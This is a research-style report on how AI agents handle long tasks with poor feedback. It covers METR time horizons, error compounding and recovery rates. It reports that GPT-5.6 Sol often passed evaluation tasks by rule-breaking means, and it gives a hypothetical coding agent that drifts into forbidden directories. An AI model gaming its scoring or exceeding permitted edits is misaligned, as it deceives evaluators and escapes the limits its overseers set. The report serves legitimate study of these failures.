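# AI agents on long tasks with poor feedback: how well they do, how they go off track, and what human feedback adds

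## What makes a task long, and what makes its feedback poor?

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools and receives the result of each action before it chooses the next. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, but tools such as a web search, a command line or a company's ordering system let it carry out work. For example, it writes a request to run a command, the command runs, and the output comes back as text for the model to continue from. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). Agents now finish many tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days, but most of the evidence comes from tasks that a program can score. Much research and planning is open-ended, meaning that nobody can fully specify success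 beforehand and somebody has to judge the result.

An agent asked to make a slow program run faster might read the code, time the program at 40 seconds, rewrite a function, time it again at 31 seconds and keep the change. Another might be asked why bus ridership in a city fell. It searches, reads, runs a few calculations and writes a report that experts will judge some days later.

The two work the same way mechanically. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) formalize the cycle in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*. At step *t*, the model chooses an action aₜ based on the context cₜ, which is all the text in front of it. The environment returns an observation oₜ, such as a timing or a page of search results. The next context is cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ), where f is whatever rule updates the text. Only this text and changes in the outside world, such as edited files, carry over from one step to the next.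 A mistake that no observation exposes therefore stays in the text the model works from. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish; researchers also call it a "trajectory" or "rollout".

The software around a model, called the harness or scaffold, runs the tools the model requests, stores notes, and controls what the model reads and when the run stops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists the usual stopping rules: a maximum number of turns, a time limit, a cap on retries, and a budget. Without any such limit, an agent that never judges its task complete can keep calling the model and its tools indefinitely. Any result about an agent therefore describes a particular combination of model and harness.

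### Many steps, much text, lasting memory

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million tokens for the current Claude models, and OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model. That is the text of several long novels, but an agent fills the window faster than that suggests, because instructions, tool results and the model's own output all count.

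When the window is nearly full, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model itself writes the summary. It keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drops redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can discard a detail whose importance only becomes clear later. The agent speeding up a program can often repair such a loss by timing the program again. If the research agent loses its reason for having rejected an explanation of the fall in ridership, it may spend an hour investigating that explanation again, and it has no measurement that would reveal the mistake. Some harnesses guard against this by storing the full log elsewhere. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed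 Agents* describes one in which the agent can reread any part of the log, including what compaction removed from its window.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three properties that the literature often conflates. "Long-horizon" describes a task that needs many decisions or actions in sequence. "Long-context" describes a model that can attend to a lot of text at once. "Long-term memory" describes a whole system that keeps information from one step or session (a continuous period of interaction) available in later ones. Any of these can occur without the others. An agent with a small context window can complete a task of thousands of steps if its harness summarises earlier work aggressively enough, though this risks errors. A shopping assistant that remembers a customer's shoe size has long-term memory but may never face a long task. A model with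 a million-token window normally starts each session without anything it learned in earlier ones, unless a developer adds a way to keep it. Anthropic's workshop *Agents that remember* (2026) starts from this limitation.

The length of a task can be measured in steps, human working time or calendar time. Chen and colleagues count steps. The best-known measure, the time horizon, uses the working time of skilled people. It is the task length at which a statistical model predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%, and it leaves out how long the agent itself takes. For calendar time, Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. The agent acts in short bursts and spends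 nearly all of that time waiting, while the supplier may raise the price or fail to answer. Even when a task like this has few steps, it can take a long time to find out whether a decision was good.

### Four properties of feedback

Feedback is any information, during or after the work, that shows an agent whether it is getting closer to what the user wants. Feedback is poor when it comes late or rarely, takes a lot of effort or money to get, is noisy, or is only loosely tied to what the user wants. Often several of these are true at once.

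The agent with the slow program gets good feedback. It can time the program after every edit and get the result within a minute, so each timing shows the effect of its latest change. A timing takes little computing. Running time is close to what the user cares about, though not identical to it, since a program can become faster by giving wrong answers.

The research agent gets feedback only after the run is over, when it is too late to change course. It receives one grade for perhaps hundreds of choices about what to read, which data to trust and which explanations to drop, and a low grade does not show which choice caused it. An expert needs hours to read the report, so the agent cannot ask for a grade after every paragraph. Experts may also disagree. The agent could count its sources or check that every section has a conclusion as often as every minute, but these checks reveal little about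 whether it has correctly explained why people stopped taking the bus.

Other kinds of work fall between these cases or beyond them:

| Kind of work | How soon | How often | Cost of a check | How closely it tracks the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | Usually seconds or minutes | After any attempt | A little computing | Exactly, if the formal statement is the right one |
| Software tests | Seconds to hours | After any change | Usually low | As far as the tests reach |
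| Running a business | Days to months | Sales daily, profit less often | Real money, sometimes for good | Closely over a year, loosely over a week |
| Research | Days to years | Rarely | Experiments and expert time | Loosely; experts differ |
| Strategic planning | Often years | Sometimes only once | The consequences of the plan | Loosely; nobody sees how the alternative would have gone |

A verifier is a program that scores results automatically, such as a proof checker or a test suite. Verifiers can still miss errors. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Test suites miss more, because a program can pass every test and fail on a case that nobody thought to include.

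Business tasks are harder to classify because their feedback can be frequent but hard to interpret. Sales figures come in every day, but a bad week may be due to the new price, the weather or a competitor. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) list 16 "messiness" factors, which are features of real work that test tasks often lack. One is that it can be hard to tell whether an effect came from the agent's own actions or from something else. Several others also concern feedback, including limited queries to a verifier, no way to check an answer partway through, and uncertainty about how a grader will weigh competing aims. They rate "write a good research paper" at between 9 and 15 of the 16, depending on the details. None of the tasks they rated from two suites of software and machine-learning work scored above 8.

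The list also shows a difference between what a grader can find out and what the agent can find out in time. The research organisation METR builds the tasks used to measure the time horizon, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes them as written instructions with an automated function that scores the result. This function makes the agent easy to evaluate, but it helps the agent during the run only if the agent can call it or build a good substitute.

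In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that a similar set of properties determines how easy it is to train AI on a task: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check is closely tied to quality, and it gives a graded score instead of a bare pass or fail. His example of a task that is hard to check is a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes a moment to propose and years to test. If he is right, a model gets less useful practice in training on tasks with poor feedback, and then little guidance when it later does them.

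Improving one property of feedback often means giving up another. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* contrasts quick automatic checks, such as having another model score the work, with expert review or real-world tests, which are dependable but cost more. The research agent faces this trade-off. It can use self-review, in which it or another copy of the model rereads the draft with no outside check. This is immediate and inexpensive, but subject to the same blind spots that produced the draft. Alternatively, a person can look at the work halfway through and point out that the ridership data leave out a bus line. This is an intervention, which is a correction, decision or piece of information that a person provides during a run. It brings in some of the experts' judgement earlier, when it can still change the result.

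### Why missing feedback matters more on a long task

Control theory, the study of how systems hold a course, explains what goes wrong without feedback. Wang and colleagues start from the equation u(t) = K(r(t) − y(t)), where r is the target, y the measured output, u the correction and K a number that sets how strongly the system reacts. A simple heating control, for example, supplies more heat the further the room is below the chosen temperature. Without y, the system has no difference to act on, and disturbances pile up without limit unless the system is stable by itself. Regulation also fails if disturbances arrive faster than corrective information can, however good the rule for reacting.

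For the agent with the slow program, r might be ten seconds and y the latest timing. The research agent has no y until the experts report. The equation is only an analogy for both agents, because feedback reaches a language model as text, and a compiler error has no size to multiply by K. An agent can also notice some of its mistakes by rereading its work, which a heating control cannot do. But the analogy does explain why poor feedback is worse on a long task, where an uncorrected error has more time to grow.

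Two ways an agent can go off track are degenerate loops and goal drift. In a degenerate loop, the agent keeps acting or reasoning in the same pattern without getting closer to its goal. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the agent repeats an earlier tool call with identical arguments and gets the same result. Goal drift is a gradual change, during a run, in what the agent is in effect pursuing. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that has permission to edit certain files and slowly extends its changes to forbidden directories.

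### The "feedback loops" gap in AI 2027

An influential attempt to estimate the size of the problem accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with professional forecasters from FutureSearch to estimate when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of their methods, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when agents would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks with objective scoring functions. It then lists what such agents would still lack for real work and adds up the time needed to close each gap.

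One gap on the list is "Feedback loops: working without externally provided feedback". Each gap has a milestone that builds on the one before it, so an agent that reaches this gap can already handle software projects that take people about a month, in codebases of more than 500,000 lines, with 80% reliability and at human cost and speed. It does so with clear instructions, unit tests (small automatic checks of parts of a program) and other reliable feedback. To cross the gap, it must do the same without the tests and with only a vague, high-level description of what the project should deliver.

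The forecasters measured its size in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6 | 0.8 to 45 |
| Jurkovic | 3 | 0.5 to 18 |
| FutureSearch | 18.3 | 1.7 to 58 |

FutureSearch considered this the largest of the seven gaps. Its forecasters expected that an agent without such feedback would have to work out what dozens of people in an organisation want, which is hard to tell and keeps changing.

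Lifland argued that a month-long project with tests already contains many vague sub-tasks, so an agent that can finish one should have most of the skill it needs for tasks with poor feedback. But he had also repeatedly seen progress on easily scored benchmarks exceed the effect on real work. Agents might be improving on checkable tasks largely by trying many things and keeping what scores well, which doesn't work without a score. He reached his figures through a series of guesses. He began with best-of-K, which means making several attempts and keeping the highest-scoring one, and supposed that losing it and other intermediate feedback would set agents back 1 to 18 months. He raised that estimate because tasks that are very hard to evaluate lack much more than best-of-K, then lowered it because the earlier milestones would already have closed much of the gap. Jurkovic used similar reasoning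 to reach a total of 12 to 24 months and expected about half of it to be closed already, which would leave 6 to 12. His median is 3 months, which he called mostly an intuitive guess.

So the forecast is better evidence that informed people took the problem seriously than of how large the problem is. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic themselves added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The LessWrong forum discussion *comments on ai 2027* also includes an objection to the whole method, which is that people are poor at guessing which abilities a task requires, so they discover further gaps once agents have crossed the ones on the list. The person replying partly agrees but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal.

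The gap is also narrower than its name suggests. The definition of a superhuman coder includes carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones are worth doing. A coding agent that isn't given tests can still write its own, run the program and see whether it crashes. The agent working on the bus ridership question can't check its explanation by running a program.

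## How long are the tasks that agents can complete, and does the figure carry over to messier work?

The usual measure of how long a task agents can complete is METR's time horizon, which is based almost entirely on work that a script can score, such as speeding up a program. By February 2026, the best model on that measure succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. METR's tasks are too short to measure much beyond that. There is less evidence on whether the same model could do 12 hours of useful work on the bus ridership question.

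### How METR arrives at the figure

METR first measures how long people take to complete the tasks. Its page of public estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes these people as contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that METR has no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and uses an expert's estimate for those.

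To test an agent, METR connects a model to a harness, adjusts the harness on a small separate set of tasks, and starts six independent runs on each task in the main set. A scoring function marks each run as a pass or a fail. Software and human reviewers then look for runs that passed by breaking the task's rules, and METR rescores those.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. In a research note of March 2026, METR sets out the model, which amounts to

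P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, whatever the value of b. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, which means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty.

If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model predicts 92% success on a one-hour task, 80% at 3 hours, 50% at 12 hours and 33% at 24 hours. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 3 hours. If b is 0.6 instead, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon drops to about 70 minutes, although the 50% horizon is still 12 hours. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the February 2026 model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, was close to this second case.

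The figure measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person writes in stages. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

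An agent with a 50% success rate may still succeed or fail consistently on many individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first measurement. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore turn some failures into successes, but GPT-5 could not do many tasks of that length.

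### The trend, and where the measurement runs out

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, its summary *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks of under four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about four hours.

In January 2026 METR revised its task set and found that recent models' time horizons were growing faster than the old tasks had indicated. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks, and 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with 109. The doubling time since 2019 is still about 196 days, though METR did not remeasure the earliest models.

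Part of the difference comes from the tasks. Between the two versions, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one GPT-4 model's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
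| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. The other rows are METR's January estimates, made before it corrected a fitting mistake. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

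In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the task set has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on just 5 of those, and no task is longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the tasks, there is little data for estimating the upper end of the curve.

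When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had never failed a task of under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed the 50% line further out. When METR used only the tasks it has kept private, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from leaving out five tasks from RE-Bench, the set of research-engineering tasks that the *AI 2027* forecasters started from. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR regards the high scores as legitimate. Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at improving a measurable quantity, but almost five of its twelve hours came from a handful of tasks with particularly informative scores.

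The human timings are noisy too. METR found that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates made without timings fall within a factor of four. In a noisy set, the lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated, and correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also took into account people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, and this raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% across all the variations in that analysis. It could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

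The growth rate is much better established than any single horizon, but it needs careful interpretation, because doubling the time a task takes humans does not always add the same amount of difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed METR's data without assuming a constant increase, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The reanalysis does not dispute the exponential growth.

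### One set of runs, three horizons

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ran into a different problem. The model often passed tasks by means that the rules did not allow, and METR detected this more often than for any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. The METR report gives three estimates from the same runs:

| How METR scored the runs that broke the rules | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
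|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit in the middle row is longer than five years of full-time work.

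A scoring function records whether a result met certain conditions, which is normally a fair stand-in for whether the agent did the task. Here, people had to decide how to count passes obtained by breaking the rules, and their decision changed the estimate more than twentyfold. No choice measures the model's ability exactly. Counting these runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks by permitted means, while counting them as successes assumes that it could. For a user who wants the work done, counting them as failures is more useful, because a run that breaks the rules may pass without doing the work.

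METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks, as well as the model, can affect the detected rate. In the end, METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend, which led it to think that the model was not far beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks.

### What METR measured in autumn 2026

In its evaluations that September, METR used a few hard tasks and relied more on what developers disclosed. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR's own tests provided supporting evidence. They included Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report, and Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model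 as quickly as possible. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including the speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments with ratings.

METR has become careful about how broadly it applies its conclusions. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", a judgment based mainly on the speedrun and information from Anthropic.

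On November 20, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

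The evaluation-design task resembles real research more closely than most of METR's earlier tasks. A model can produce a complete, runnable evaluation that measures nothing worth knowing, and no test suite would detect this. But a result of zero is hard to interpret, because it shows that the models fell below the researchers' standard but not how far below, or whether this year's models came closer than last year's.

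### Messier tasks and stricter reviewers

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate eight-hour jobs. The people it times on the tasks have little context, like a new hire or a freelancer, so a professional who knows the project would often finish sooner. Most of the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that an algorithm can't score.

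The original 2025 analysis tested the third reason with the list of 16 messiness factors from Kwa, West and colleagues. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but when the researchers split the tasks by messiness, the horizon followed a similar upward trend in the subsets, with more noise. The models dated from early 2025 or earlier, so the performance levels are out of date, but the comparison of trends is still the best direct support for applying the growth rate to messier work.

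However, none of the rated tasks was as messy as writing a good research paper. The researchers compared clean tasks with somewhat less clean ones, and every task had an automatic score, so the finding is weak evidence about tasks where the feedback itself is poor.

In August 2025 METR addressed the same question by comparing automatic scores with a review of the whole piece of work, rather than by choosing messier tasks. Agents performed substantially worse under the review. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) similarly reports that software maintainers rejected half of the agent-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. The maintainers objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of the projects' conventions.

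A change that fails review may need only a short repair, so these rejections don't mean that half the work was worthless. But they do show why no fixed reduction turns an automatic horizon into a realistic one. If reviewers reject half of the passing work at every task length, the agent with h = 12 hours and b = 1 sees its success rate fall from 50% to 25% at 12 hours and from 92% to 46% at one hour. The original rate is below 100% at every task length, so the new rate is always below 50%, and the agent has no 50% horizon. If reviewers rejected more work on long tasks than on short ones, the agent might still have a 50% horizon, but it would be shorter by some other amount. Estimating it requires knowing how the rejection rate varies with task length, not only the average rate.

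An evaluation of a more recent model, Claude Mythos 5, showed the contrast between the two kinds of task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model had solved before in METR's tests, and the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its ability, though it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. This is one research task and METR gives no score for it, but a scoring function normally prevents such errors by defining what counts as success.

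METR's July 2025 study of other fields applied the time horizon to nine benchmarks in scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. The horizons grew at rates broadly similar to the original seven-month doubling, but their lengths differed widely. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The similar growth rates are good evidence that growth is not limited to software. They are weaker evidence about open-ended work, because benchmarks in robotics or mathematics still have a defined way of scoring success.

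### A delay, or a different ability?

Agents' progress on messy work may follow the same curve with a delay. If the horizon on messy tasks is a tenth of the horizon on clean ones and both double at the same rate, the messy horizon is 3.3 doublings behind. That is a little under two years at seven months per doubling, or about 14 months at the 131-day rate. METR made a similar calculation in 2025, arguing that even a tenfold error in its measurements would shift the arrival of a given capability by only around two years. The similar trends across messiness levels and across nine benchmarks support this reading. If it is right, a low horizon for research today is weak evidence that research will stay beyond agents' abilities.

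The calculation depends on the two rates being equal. If clean horizons doubled every four months and messy ones every eight, a tenfold gap would become eightyfold after two years. The rates could plausibly differ because developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a score determines what it learns. Wei's argument about verification implies that this works best where checking is quick and reliable. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks which are harder to verify may not have had the same speedup. If so, part of the recent rise in the time horizon reflects practice that research and planning tasks can't easily provide.

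*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) makes the strongest claim of this kind. It compares projections of METR's 80% horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. The projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied.

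The benchmark figures in Naam's comparison are extrapolated from another index of AI capability, because METR had not measured those models, and four months is a short period from which to infer a growth rate. The two sides also use different tasks, so the ratios reflect every difference between a company's work and METR's suite, not just messiness. Even so, they suggest that the headline horizon is a poor estimate of how much ordinary work an agent can take over. The slower growth matters more to Naam's case than the size of the gap, because a large but constant gap would fit the delay reading.

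The older evidence for equal growth rates comes from automatically scored tasks, and most of it predates the acceleration that Epoch AI describes, so it doesn't rule out that the two rates have since diverged. METR's new judgement tasks could help test this if researchers give them to successive models and grade the results finely enough to detect small improvements. Every design failed on the evaluation-design task, so there is no growth rate to compare on that task yet.

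## Why do small errors build up over a long run?

In the simplest model of a long run, every step has the same small chance e of an error that spoils the result, whatever happened before. The agent then completes n steps without such an error with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, its chance of success is 90% over 10 steps, 37% over 100 and 0.7% over 500.

Agents also repair some of their errors. If an agent catches and repairs a share r of them, only e(1 − r) of its steps do lasting damage, and its chance of success is about (1 − e(1 − r))^n. This is approximate because a repair takes extra steps, which can go wrong too. For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives:

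| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 61% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Only the product e(1 − r) matters, so repairing 95% of errors instead of 90% helps as much as halving the error rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates the task length at which the chance of success falls to one half when no errors are repaired. It is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. This gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show up on a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long.

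Poor feedback does harm by lowering r. When the agent speeding up a program breaks something, it often gets an error message or an odd timing within a minute. If the bus ridership agent loses a bus line while merging two files at step 30, no tool reports a problem, and every later calculation uses the incomplete data. The two agents may make errors equally often, but more of the bus ridership agent's errors go uncorrected.

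Late feedback can be nearly as bad as none, because a run may fail before the error is repaired. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as sound, contaminated by an error, or failed. A contaminated run can recover or fail at each step. Suppose the chance of failure is 5% per step. If the chance of repair is 20% per step, 80% of errors end in recovery. If evidence of a mistake is so scarce that the chance of repair is only 2%, 29% of errors do.

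### How often agents recover

Measured recovery rates are mostly far below 90%. In *GTAGym* (2026), a set of video-game tasks, agents recovered from 179 of 565 first errors (32%) within ten decisions. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, later repaired 19% of its wrong steps on two tool-use benchmarks. Using these rates directly in the formula would overstate the damage, because some unrepaired errors are harmless.

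Agents are especially unlikely to recover from an error when they get no sign of it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examines office-style computer workflows of more than 60 steps across several applications. Bad decisions caused more of the failures than misclicks or typing mistakes. These decisions produced no error message, their effects spread for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the last step. Greater general ability did not help agents much in noticing errors. Two of the agents differed by 49 percentage points in how often they succeeded from a clean start, but by only 3 in how often they noticed an error already present in the run.

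*ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a survival simulation, found a similar contrast. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after much trial and error. They were worse at preparing ahead and remembering final steps when no error message prompted them. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of feedback, since a bad decision may be harder to repair than a misclick even when someone points it out.

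### Do agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, applied the simple model to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He replaced steps with minutes of human working time and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute. The agent's 50% horizon h is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and its success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

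This fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of the 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that were an hour and a half long, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was more than 20%.

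In January, Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale and k shows how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Two weeks later, Ord gave up the constant half-life in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If the new reading is right, an agent that has survived the start of a task is less likely to fail later.

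However, the same curve appears if the risk never changes within a task but some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes for some agent and half have one of 8 hours. In the pooled data, the apparent chance of failing is 27% in the first half hour but only 4.5% in the half hour after the fourth hour. It falls because the longer tasks on which the agent succeeds are almost all of the easier kind, not because any task has become safer. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Hamilton warned that length and difficulty are hard to separate in METR's data.

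METR's repeated runs show that tasks do differ in this way. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and on the rest its runs either all succeeded or all failed. If it had the same half-life on every task, six runs of the same task would all end alike only 3% to 7% of the time. For tasks of this length, the outcome therefore depends more on the task than on luck during the run. Many of the failures seem to come less from accumulated slips than from some part of the task that the model cannot do.

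Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no success curve of this kind can show that risk falls during a task. If METR's curve is shallow enough (b below 1), it could result from constant, falling or rising risk, depending on the mix of tasks. Repeated runs are more informative, and Zhao's reanalysis of them found no clear sign of falling risk for any model and suggested rising risk for several of the stronger ones. That conclusion holds only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which METR's data cannot confirm.

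### The same step gets harder in a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption directly with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, attempted the same 100 chains at two lengths, eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the chain went on to step 48. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the shorter chains and 13.4% in the longer ones. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps.

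Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave that model the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the failure rate returned to that of a short chain. Splitting a long task can therefore help if someone or something can check the intermediate value. The models used no tools in this experiment, so the effect may differ in size for agents. But the error rate e for a given step clearly isn't always fixed.

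### Do errors breed errors?

An agent's mistakes stay in the text it works from, which could make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and added its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without error less than half the time.

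The researchers then replaced the record of earlier turns with one where they controlled the share of wrong answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurately models added at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free record, but planted errors made them less accurate too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to models being trained to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

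Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This doesn't show that they corrected earlier mistakes, because the test counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total. After a mistake, a reasoning model could pass every later turn and still finish with the wrong sum.

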